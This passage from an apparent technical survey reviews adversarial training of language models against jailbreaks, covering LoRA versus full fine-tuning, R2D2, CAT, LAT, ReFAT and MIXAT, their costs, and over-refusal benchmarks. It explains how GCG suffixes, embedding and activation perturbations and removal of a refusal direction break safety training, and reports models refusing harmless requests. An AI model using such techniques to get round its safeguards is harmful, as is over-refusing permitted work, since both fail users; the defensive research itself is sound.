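ASR fell with every round, and the LoRA models kept nearly all of their general ability. LoRA's advantage over the alternative is hard to interpret because the two methods differ in both the objective and the weights they train. Supervised tuning beat DPO in the single-round experiment, so the objective may explain much of the gap. Training in rounds was less effective than training on all 15 types at once, which left ASR at 0.45% on Llama and 7.8% on Qwen.

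Three rounds may be too few to show the harm from stacking adapters. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. The LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully tuned ones, and those with the lowest ranks did worst. The problem may be milder in safety training, because every round teaches some form of refusal, whereas the six tasks were unrelated. A developer could avoid it by retraining a single adapter from the original model whenever new attacks appear.

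### Is the safety update separate from the model's other abilities?

Mou and colleagues have a geometric explanation for LoRA's mild side effects. A singular value decomposition, $W = USV^{\top}$, breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength. The columns of $V$ are the input directions. If the safety update responds to different inputs from those the original matrix mainly uses, the argument goes, the two should not interfere. The condition is

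$$V_{\Delta}^{\top} V_0 \approx 0$$

where $V_{\Delta}$ holds the strongest input directions of the update $W - W_0$ and $V_0$ holds those of $W_0$. Each entry of the product is the cosine similarity between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line.

Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest directions on each side and reported the matrices with the most overlap. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, but it shifted the model's internal activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. Adapters they trained on code and finance overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage to general ability.

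These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't show that LoRA puts the safety update in special directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. The largest similarity between two random sets of eight directions would be about 0.04, rising to about 0.06 across a couple of hundred matrices. A figure below 0.1 is therefore close to what chance would produce, and the high overlap under full fine-tuning is the more surprising result. The test also covers only the eight strongest of up to 4,096 input directions, so the update could still interfere with the rest.

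Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA updates overlapped with the original weights only slightly less than full fine-tuning updates did, and their attempts to reduce the overlap had little success. Adding a penalty for overlap during training made no significant difference. Removing the overlap after training weakened the model's safety until they scaled up the rest of the update, and even then the balance between safety and reasoning improved on only some tests.

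Shuttleworth and colleagues found, by contrast, that LoRA often adds strong new directions unlike any in the original matrix, and that these cause forgetting. In RoBERTa, the number of new directions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the amount the model forgot. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, shrinking the strongest new direction in each matrix removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%. None of their models learned to refuse requests, but the results cast doubt on the idea that dissimilarity from the original weights is protective in general.

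Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for separate safety directions in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful responses. When they kept only the part of the new update along these directions, the models retained more of the mathematical gain than with random directions, but also more of the harm. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part along these directions, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions, which do not seem to control safety specifically.

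Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning after training on a single task, even when both learn the task equally well. Near-perpendicular directions may contribute to this difference, but the evidence that they are the main cause is weak.

### Reasoning models and how small an adapter can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest instead that refusal requires only a small change and that full fine-tuning makes a needlessly large one. They worked with *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Safety training often makes these models worse at reasoning, an effect some researchers call the "safety tax".

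The experiment used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training data paired harmful requests with a one-sentence thought saying that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran full fine-tuning for five epochs and LoRA for ten, and tested the model after every epoch. Testing after every epoch is fairer than comparing only the final models, because it shows how much reasoning ability is lost with each method at a given level of safety.

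Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA reached about the same level of safety as full fine-tuning on two sets of undisguised harmful requests. It also kept performance on mathematics, science and programming close to the original, with small losses in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on programming. They excluded jailbreak tests as out of scope, so the results don't show that such a small adapter can resist disguised requests.

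They then reduced the adapter on the 14-billion-parameter model to see how much of it was necessary:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on a mathematics test and close to the best on a science test.
- **Matrices.** Adapting the MLP matrices alone worked about as well as adapting attention too. Adapting only the "up projection", one of three matrices in each MLP, was as good or better, while the "down projection" alone was clearly worse.
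- **Layers.** Of the model's 48 layers, adapting only layers 17 to 32 worked nearly as well as adapting all of them. Layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 gave worse results.

To explain why a low rank might suffice, they analysed a simplified linear model that has learned one task perfectly and then trains on another. Full fine-tuning learns the new task and forgets the old one. If the new task needs rank $r_{\text{new}}$ and the adapter has at least that rank, LoRA learns the new task almost perfectly, and the loss on the old one satisfies

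$$L_{\text{old}} \le C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

apart from a negligible term. $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and $d_{\text{old}}$ is the *intrinsic dimension* of the old task, roughly the number of directions over which its weights are spread. Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4. If $d_{\text{old}}$ is 118.5, the loss on the old task is at most 2.5% of $C$. If it is 15.5, the limit rises to 19%, and if it is 1.2, the formula guarantees nothing. Spare rank is therefore harmless only when the old ability is spread widely. The proof also assumes that the two tasks depend on perpendicular sets of inputs, so it can't serve as independent evidence for that part of Mou and colleagues' explanation.

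According to the theory, LoRA should do worse when the ability being preserved is simpler than reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2 1.5B, an ordinary chat model, and LoRA did not balance safety and instruction following well. But Mou and colleagues got good results with LoRA on four ordinary chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Model size or training data could explain the failure on the small model just as well as the simplicity of its task.

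### How sensitive are the results to the settings?

Experiments on rank can mislead when $\alpha$ stays fixed, because changing the rank also changes the scale $\alpha/r$. With $\alpha$ at 16, raising the rank from 4 to 20 lowers the scale from 4 to 0.8. Mou and colleagues report that very high ranks weakened the safety gain slightly, but the smaller scale could be the cause. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that $\alpha$ itself matters, since models with $\alpha = 8$ learned their task as well as models with $\alpha = 2r$ but forgot more.

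The learning rate probably matters more than the rank. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama 2 7B averaged 77.6% accuracy at a learning rate near 0.0002, but only 66.2% at 0.00005 and 61.1% at 0.0005. Lee and colleagues compared standard LoRA with nine proposed improvements and found that all peaked within one or two percentage points of each other once each had a suitable learning rate. Of 64 earlier papers on LoRA methods, 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also found narrow ranges of good learning rates. In its mathematics tests, standard LoRA lost about seven points of accuracy at a batch size of 256, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, made little difference to most methods.

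None of those three papers measured refusal, and the best settings for it may differ. A high learning rate might lower ASR but raise over-refusal, so a developer should measure both when tuning it. Some of the differences between published defences may also come from how carefully each team chose its settings.

Rank may also affect how widely a trained behaviour spreads. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied Qwen2.5 32B fine-tuned to write insecure code, which can also make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. At a fixed learning rate, higher ranks taught the coding behaviour more precisely, and the wider misbehaviour fell almost to zero. If refusal works the same way, a low rank might help the model refuse new attacks but also make it refuse more harmless requests, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

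The results of LoRA fine-tuning can also depend on the random seed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to flag unsafe prompts and repeated each run with different seeds. For four kinds of LoRA classifier, the rate of wrongly flagged harmless prompts had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percentage points between seeds, while scores on WildJailbreak varied by only 2 to 3 points. Chat models may vary less between seeds, but a single run is weak evidence about over-refusal.

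Good settings can't make up for unsuitable training data. Zhang and colleagues found that their multilingual training made models less safe on MultiJail, a separate set of harmful prompts in ten languages. Gemma 2 2B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3 8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama 3 8B's rise was not statistically significant. Full fine-tuning raised Gemma's rate almost as much, to 19.8%, and no learning rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.0002 produced an overall improvement.

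Changing the responses worked better. A language model had classed about a third of o1-mini's responses as borderline, such as those that discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply refusing. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on the simple refusals, the rate of unsafe responses fell from its original 12.5% to 5.9% on Llama and from 5.7% to 4.0% on Qwen. Gemma's rate, at 12.0%, was still higher than before training. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Refuse without Refusal* that explanations protect better than bare refusals. The results may differ because those explanations clearly declined the request, while some of o1-mini's responses partly engaged with it.

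LoRA did not preserve general ability in this experiment either. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by five to eight points on all three models, and training only on simple refusals did not prevent the drop. The learning rate was twenty times the one Mou and colleagues used, which may be part of the reason.

Whatever settings a developer chooses, later fine-tuning can weaken the safety training, even when the data is harmless. However, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that how much safety changes, and even whether it falls or rises, depends on the model, the test and the judge.

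## How can attacks be generated during training?

The model learns less from a static attack set as training goes on. Suppose all 1,000 prompts in a set worked on the original model. After one pass through the data, the model might refuse 950 of them almost every time, so those prompts would then add very little to the loss.

The obvious approach is to attack the current model before every update, but searching for text is slow. At each step, GCG uses gradients to shortlist changes to the suffix, then runs the model on about 500 candidate prompts to see which works best. A full attack of 500 steps therefore takes about 250,000 runs of the model. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GCG took 20 minutes per prompt, so generating eight new prompts for each of their 500 training updates would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. They avoided most of this computation by reusing old attacks. Later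 methods mostly attack the model's internal representations instead of the text.

### The three-part loss

Mazeika and colleagues trained with a loss in three parts, which most later methods keep in some form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_s\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_b\mid x_b)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

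Here $\hat{x}$ is the attacked request, $\hat{y}$ is the harmful response the attack is meant to produce, and $y_s$ is a refusal. The last term uses a harmless request $x_b$ and its helpful answer $y_b$.

The away term makes the harmful response less likely. If the model gives that response a probability of 90%, the term is 2.3, and at 1% it is 0.01. The away term alone would suppress only that response, and the model could switch to a different harmful answer or to gibberish. The toward term therefore raises the probability of a refusal. A model could satisfy both terms by refusing everything, so the usefulness term trains it to keep answering ordinary requests.

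Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the away term with $\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})$ because the original form gave them a much worse trade-off between safety and usefulness. Their version has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when the harmful response has a probability of 1% and −13.8 at one in a million, so training can keep lowering the probability long after the response has become very rare. In early experiments the away term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. To prevent this, Xhonneux and colleagues clamped the away and toward terms once they fell below set thresholds. They also gave the usefulness term twice the weight of each of the others and included seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

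### R2D2: updating a pool of suffixes

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench in early 2024, perturbs the text itself. The attack can put any tokens in the suffix but leaves the request as it is. Training starts with a pool of 180 attacked prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current model.
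3. Compute the three-part loss on the improved prompts and update the model.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

Five steps are enough to be useful because each prompt goes back into the pool and the next round continues from it. Over 500 updates, each place in the pool gets about 110 steps of GCG on average, less than a quarter of a full attack. The training suffixes are therefore probably weaker than those a determined attacker would find. R2D2 still gave strong protection against GCG, though much less against dissimilar attacks such as PAIR.

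The run used 128 GPU-hours in all. Mazeika and colleagues appear to have trained all of the model's weights, without LoRA.

### Continuous adversarial training: shifting the embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, before doing anything else with it. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues published a few months after R2D2, adds a small shift $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the harmful request. The attack starts from an initial shift and repeats

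$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta)\big), \qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

where $E(x)$ is the request's original embeddings and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\delta$ shows how to change each number to make the harmful response more likely. The method takes ten such steps, keeping every token's shift within the distance $\epsilon$, and then updates the model with the three-part loss on the shifted request.

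For the 7B models, $\epsilon$ was between 5% and 7.5% of the average length of a token embedding. Some limit is necessary, because attacks that could make unlimited shifts to the embeddings succeeded against every model, including the adversarially trained ones. All training used LoRA on every linear layer, with the frozen weights stored in 4-bit form to save memory.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a preference objective, which they call CAPO, in place of the three-part loss. Let $h$ be the rise in the refusal's log-probability since the start of training, minus the rise in the harmful response's. CAPO minimises

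$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Xhonneux and colleagues usually set $\beta = 0.25$, which gives $h$ a target of 2, so the refusal becomes about seven times more likely relative to the harmful response. The loss rises again if $h$ goes past the target. This discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything, and they could leave out the harmless training data.

A simple experiment on Gemma 2B suggests that the shifts themselves provide the protection. Training with the same kind of objective but no attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, or one prompt in the 40-prompt test. With CAPO and a single large attack step, the rate fell by 62.5 points, from 70% to 7.5%. Using one step also took much less compute than the usual ten, although it reduced general ability slightly more.

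### Why a shifted embedding need not be text

In a model whose embeddings had only two numbers each, the token "write" might be at (1, 0), "describe" at (0.6, 0.8) and "translate" at (0, 1). An attack with $\epsilon = 0.05$ might add (0.03, 0.04) to "write", giving (1.03, 0.04). No token has that embedding, and the nearest is still "write", so converting the result back into text would undo the attack. The same is true of most shifted embeddings in a real model, where each embedding has thousands of numbers but the vocabulary has only a limited set of points.

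Attacks that change token embeddings directly are fast because they don't have to keep to the vocabulary. They can move every number in the embeddings a little in the direction the gradient indicates, and the gradient is accurate for small moves. A text attack has to replace one token with another, and the gradient is much less accurate for a change that large. This is why Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) tests hundreds of candidate replacements at each step.

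The embedding attack is fast, but its coverage is limited. "Describe" is 0.89 away from "write", about 18 times the distance the attack may move, so training near "write" never includes even this simple substitution. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request changes many tokens and usually adds more, whereas the embedding attack keeps the original number of tokens. Training also covers points such as (1.03, 0.04) that nobody can send through a chat window.

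Protection can still carry over to text if a small shift in the embeddings and a real jailbreak have similar effects deeper in the model. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, but their reported p-value is what a sample of only four models would give. The correlation was also measured on suffix attacks, so it is weak evidence about attacks that reword the request.

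### Latent adversarial training: shifting the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes its changes further inside the model, in the *activations* that one layer passes to the next. Earlier versions only made the safe response less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added a target, so that the attack also steers the model towards a particular harmful response. For a perturbation $\delta$, the attack minimises

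$$-\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_\theta(y_s\mid x,\delta)\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

The attack perturbs the model's activations at the request's tokens, but not at the response's. It optimises the perturbation to make the harmful response more likely and the refusal less likely. The model then trains on the opposite objective with the perturbation still in place.

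On Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. Attacking four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than attacking one. They chose the size of the perturbation by trial, and combined the method with attacks on the embeddings. They targeted deeper layers because activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do. For example, a small shift in the activations might change whether a request looks harmful, without the attack having to find wording that has the same effect.

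The loss requires both a harmful response and a refusal for each request. Sheshadri and colleagues had Mistral 7B write the requests, Zephyr 7B comply with them and Llama 2 7B refuse them. For Llama 3 8B, they replaced the usual usefulness term with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on harmless conversations. This generally preserved the model's abilities better.

Removing the harmful target from the attack, so that it only discouraged refusal, gave Llama 3 8B similar or slightly worse protection in most tests, but much worse protection against GCG and against attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer.

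LAT also works with LoRA. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reimplemented it with rank-64 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices. The attack changed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, took 16 steps and kept the perturbation's length below 6.0. This limit isn't comparable with CAT's $\epsilon$, because it is an absolute length in a different part of the model. The model was updated four times after each round of attack, which spread the search's computation over several updates.

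### ReFAT: removing the refusal feature

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) does away with the search. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, built on earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find this *refusal feature*, they average the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation $h$ gives

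$$h' = h-\hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}h)$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and the refusal feature points along the first axis, $h'$ is (0, 4). The model loses this signal that the request is harmful but keeps the rest of $h$.

ReFAT removes the feature from harmful requests with a set probability and trains the model to refuse anyway. It leaves harmless requests unchanged. The perturbation has no distance limit to tune, because it always removes the whole component along one direction. ReFAT also has no away term, so the developer needs no harmful responses. The direction changes as the model learns, so ReFAT recalculates it every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Yu and colleagues trained three models this way, with LoRA on all linear layers.

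Yu and colleagues had good evidence that real jailbreaks act on this feature. On all three models, successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates moved the activations in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature. When the researchers restored the feature to its usual level for harmful requests, almost all of these attacks stopped working.

They also claim, on weaker evidence, that removing the feature approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared refusal features with 99 random directions and found that the refusal features from the last few layers were among the most damaging. But most random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions probably have little effect on refusal, so the comparison doesn't rule out a more damaging optimised attack.

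The trained models' remaining failures also suggest that one direction is not enough. Some GCG suffixes got past the trained Llama 3 8B by leading it to answer in Italian or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues calculated the direction from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using more varied instructions.

### MIXAT: shifting the embeddings of reworded prompts

CAT explores only the area around the plain request, whereas *MIXAT* (2025) also shifts the embeddings of requests that PAP, the persuasion attack, has already reworded. In the two-number example, PAP might replace "write" with "describe", and the shift might then take (0.6, 0.8) to (0.63, 0.84). CAT could never reach that point from "write". The set of attacks is

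$$\{\,x'+\delta : x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings of $x$. For each training example, the method draws a rewording at random from 40 persuasion strategies. The rewordings cost less than $1 per run to generate, so nearly all of the expense is in the embedding attack and the training.

A mixing parameter $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in LoRA) sets the probability that a batch uses reworded requests, with a default of 0.5. The other batches apply the embedding attack to plain requests, so $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary CAT. Low values left the models weaker against PAP, and high values could leave them weaker against plain requests, which they had seen too rarely in training.

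The paper also tested a version that trained on reworded prompts and on shifted plain prompts, but never on prompts that were both reworded and shifted. This version generally protected less well, so the full method's benefit seems to come partly from shifting the reworded prompts, not just from using more kinds of training data.

Like CAT, the method uses LoRA, so a developer can adjust its strength afterwards without training again. *MIXAT* multiplied the finished adapter on Zephyr 7B by factors from 0 to 1.5. Larger factors lowered ASR but also reduced usefulness, mainly through over-refusal at factors above 1. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the protection with little loss of usefulness.

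### Comparing the costs

The table compares the five methods. Yu and colleagues counted forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradients. The GPU times and prices are estimates from *MIXAT* for 7B models, and the R2D2 figures in them come from Mazeika and colleagues.

| Method | What the attack changes | Forward / backward passes | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
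|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens in a suffix | 2,566 / 6 | 128 (A100) | $192 |
| CAT | Embeddings of the plain request | 11 / 11 | 13.3 (A100) | $20 |
| LAT | Activations in several layers | 11 / 11 | 1.7 (H200) | $8 |
| ReFAT | One direction in the activations | 1.5 / 1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| MIXAT | Embeddings of plain and reworded requests | Not reported | 8 (A100) or 2.1 (H200) | $11 |

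Ordinary refusal training needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and ReFAT adds half a forward pass on average. CAT and LAT need about ten times as much compute as ordinary training, and R2D2 needs far more than either.

How much more computing R2D2 needs depends heavily on the training settings assumed. Xhonneux and colleagues say their methods use at least 299 times less computing than R2D2, which is the figure for CAPO. By the same count, CAT uses about 700 times less. But they assumed that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues reported 500 updates with eight each. With the reported settings, R2D2 would use only about 45 times as many passes as CAT.

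Counting passes also exaggerates the difference in practice, because a GPU can test many of GCG's candidate prompts at once. Sheshadri and colleagues calculated that R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as their method but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. CAT costs about a tenth as much as R2D2, according to the price estimates in the table.

The cheaper methods differ in cost partly because they ran for different numbers of updates: 760 for CAT, 300 for MIXAT and 100 for LAT. On the same two A100s, a MIXAT update took about 48 seconds and a CAT update about 32, so MIXAT was cheaper overall only because it ran for fewer updates. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of MIXAT's training examples raised its cost to about $80, even with the GCG search cut to 100 steps.

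### Simulating many kinds of jailbreak

More recent work tries to make the internal attacks more varied. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, 2026) argue that methods such as LAT and ReFAT use a single perturbation at each step and therefore train against only one kind of harmful behaviour. This criticism is a little unfair to LAT, which calculates a separate perturbation for each request and aims at a different harmful response each time. It fits ReFAT better, because ReFAT removes the same direction from every harmful request in a batch.

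Chen and colleagues learn a whole set of directions, $v_1,\dots,v_K$, without using any jailbreak prompts or harmful responses. They add each direction to the activations in an early layer and measure the average change $c_k$ it causes in a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. The attack then chooses the directions to maximise

$$\big\lVert\,[c_1,\dots,c_K]\,\big\rVert_*$$

This quantity, the *nuclear norm*, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is larger when the changes are strong, consistent across requests and different from one another. For example, it is 2 for two perpendicular changes of length 1, but about 1.41 for two identical ones.

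This objective does not refer to harm. It works because the model starts by refusing, so a large change in its behaviour often means it complies. A large change could also produce nonsense, so Chen and colleagues checked the responses. Both the success rate and the number of distinct meanings among the responses rose as the search went on. Some directions led to role-play, others to code or to answers in other languages.

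The model then learns to refuse under all of these directions. Unlike LAT and ReFAT, the method also applies the perturbation to harmless requests, where it penalises departures from the original model's predictions. Chen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 ordinary ones and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. Their method had lower harmfulness scores than four earlier methods in 20 of 21 combinations of model and attack.

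To test whether the variety of perturbations mattered, Chen and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5 7B with no perturbation, one targeted direction, all 512 learned directions, or only the 64 most dissimilar ones. The 64 directions protected the model as well as the full set, and both sets protected it better than the single direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of directions. The experiment shows that most of the 512 directions were unnecessary, but a fairer test of variety would also have included 64 similar directions. The single direction also differed from the learned ones in that its search aimed at a fixed harmful response.

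The method still only adds vectors to the model's activations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this explores a limited region around the activations that the plain requests produce, however many directions the search finds.

*Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 conference paper, uses similar simulated jailbreaks to train a separate component instead of the model's weights. The attack starts from the activations of requests the model refuses and pushes them in varied directions to imitate a successful jailbreak. The component learns to move such activations back towards refusal and to leave the activations of harmless requests unchanged. ASR was mostly below 5% across three models and six families of attack. The component must run alongside the model, so anyone who obtains the weights can leave it out. A LoRA adapter avoids this problem because a developer can merge it into the weights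 before release.

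## What does the training cost in refused harmless requests and lost ability?

A model can reach a low ASR without learning to recognise harm. Suppose a developer trains it to refuse harmful requests disguised as elaborate stories. The model could fit this data by refusing any story that contains a harmful request, or by refusing all elaborate stories. Both rules would give an ASR near zero on a test made of similar attacks. But the second rule would also refuse harmless requests in the same style, such as a novelist's long set-up for a scene of dialogue.

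### An experiment on Llama 3

Gupta and colleagues measured how far training pushes a model towards the cruder rule. They started with 2,388 WildJailbreak prompts that sometimes jailbroke Llama 3 8B, as judged by a majority of three classifiers, and took the half that succeeded most often. The other half offered little to learn from, since 76% of its prompts had succeeded at most three times in 64 tries.

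They trained rank-16 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer, using the model's own safe responses as targets. For comparison, they also trained on a random half of the pool and on a control set of ordinary harmless prompts, with the model's own answers as targets. Two mixed sets alternated the attacked prompts one to one with harmless WildJailbreak prompts written in the style of an attack. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on test prompts from WildJailbreak and from WildGuardMix, a separate collection.

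| Training set | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | Jailbreak-like harmless refused, WildJailbreak | Jailbreak-like harmless refused, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless refused, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
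| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest half cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 11.5% to 2.1%, but the model then refused five in six of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It had mostly learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak, though it also refused about a third of plain harmless prompts, which don't have that style.

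The attack data caused most of the increase in refusals. In the control run, fine-tuning on ordinary prompts raised refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts by 10 percentage points, compared with 61 for the hardest half. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, refusals rose from 14.3% to 90.0% after training on attacks but only to 17.6% in the control run. However, the control run also lowered the smaller model's ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, so the attacks account for only part of the fall to 1.1% after training on them.

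Mixing in jailbreak-like harmless prompts lowered the 8B model's refusal rate on harmless WildJailbreak prompts from 83.8% to 49.0%, while ASR rose from 2.1% to 5.1%. Mixing worked less well on WildGuardMix, where the two mixed models refused far more harmless prompts than the original model, although their ASRs of 2.9% and 4.4% were about the same as before any training. The harmless training prompts came from WildJailbreak, which may explain the difference.

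Without mixing, training on the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half made little difference. With mixing, the hardest half gave a lower ASR (5.1% against 7.9%) but more refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts (49.0% against 30.0%), and the 3B model showed the same trade-off. Harder prompts seem to make the model more likely to refuse without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

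### What the over-refusal tests measure

A model can refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word, because of its style, or for no obvious reason, and no single test covers all three cases.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether models refuse requests because of alarming words. There are 25 prompts in each of ten types, including words with two meanings, violence in video games and private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, made with small edits, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that answers everything would do well on the harmless prompts but badly on these. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters' private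 details.

Every XSTest prompt is a single sentence, so the test can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. After Llama 2 7B was trained on general instructions and only the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, it refused 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts but 54% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that XSTest has also become too easy for many newer models. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones that still look suspicious, and kept the 80,000 that at least two of three other models judged safe. A harder subset of about 1,000 contains only those that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of this subset and GPT-4o 7%. Selecting prompts this way makes the subset sensitive, but its refusal rates are a poor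 guide to everyday use. The selection probably also concentrates labelling errors, because models are right to refuse harmful prompts that slipped through the filter.

Ordinary queries rarely trigger a refusal, but they make up most of what users send. If a share $q$ of harmless requests look like jailbreaks, the overall rate of over-refusal is

$$R = q\,R_{\text{style}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{plain}}$$

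where $R_{\text{style}}$ and $R_{\text{plain}}$ are the refusal rates on jailbreak-like and plain harmless requests. Suppose $q$ is 1%. For the 8B model trained on the hardest half with mixing, $R$ would be 0.5% + 14.2% = 14.7%, and nearly all of it would come from plain requests. Gupta and colleagues argue that the jailbreak-like rate is the right one to report because it is the hard part of the problem. For most users, though, the rise from 4.5% to 14.3% on plain prompts would matter more. The rate in practice may be lower, since a test set built for safety research probably touches on sensitive subjects more often than everyday conversation does.

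*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measured how often models refused 500 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. R2D, an existing safety method for reasoning models, often made models refuse substantially more of them. The paper's own method kept refusals relatively low, though not always negligible.

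Subject matter can change the measured refusal rate just as much. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with separate safety classifiers, handed about 8% of the tasks in a broad index to an older model. Another tester reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. These refusals came from the added safeguards, not adversarial training, but the choice of test questions can affect the measured rate for either.

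Deciding what counts as a refusal is hard. When Irpan and colleagues checked their automated judge by hand on 104 responses, chosen to favour borderline cases, they agreed with it 79% of the time on refusals of harmless prompts and 91% of the time on unsafe responses. The judge also did not measure the quality of answers, so a vague or unhelpful reply counted as a success.

Loss of general ability is usually a smaller problem than over-refusal when developers use low-rank adapters, but standard tests may miss subtler damage. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore the disguise around a request might also learn to ignore details that matter. Gupta and colleagues did not test general ability, so their training's effect on it is unknown.

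### Comparing defences at equal over-refusal

Suppose defence A has an ASR of 2% and refuses 40% of harmless prompts, while defence B has an ASR of 5% and refuses 10%. These figures don't show which is better, because A may simply be set to refuse more. If A's ASR rises to 12% when it is weakened to refuse 10% of harmless prompts, B is the better defence at that refusal rate.

A simplified model makes this clearer. Imagine that a chat model gives each prompt $x$ a danger score $s(x)$ and refuses when the score is above a threshold $t$. Then

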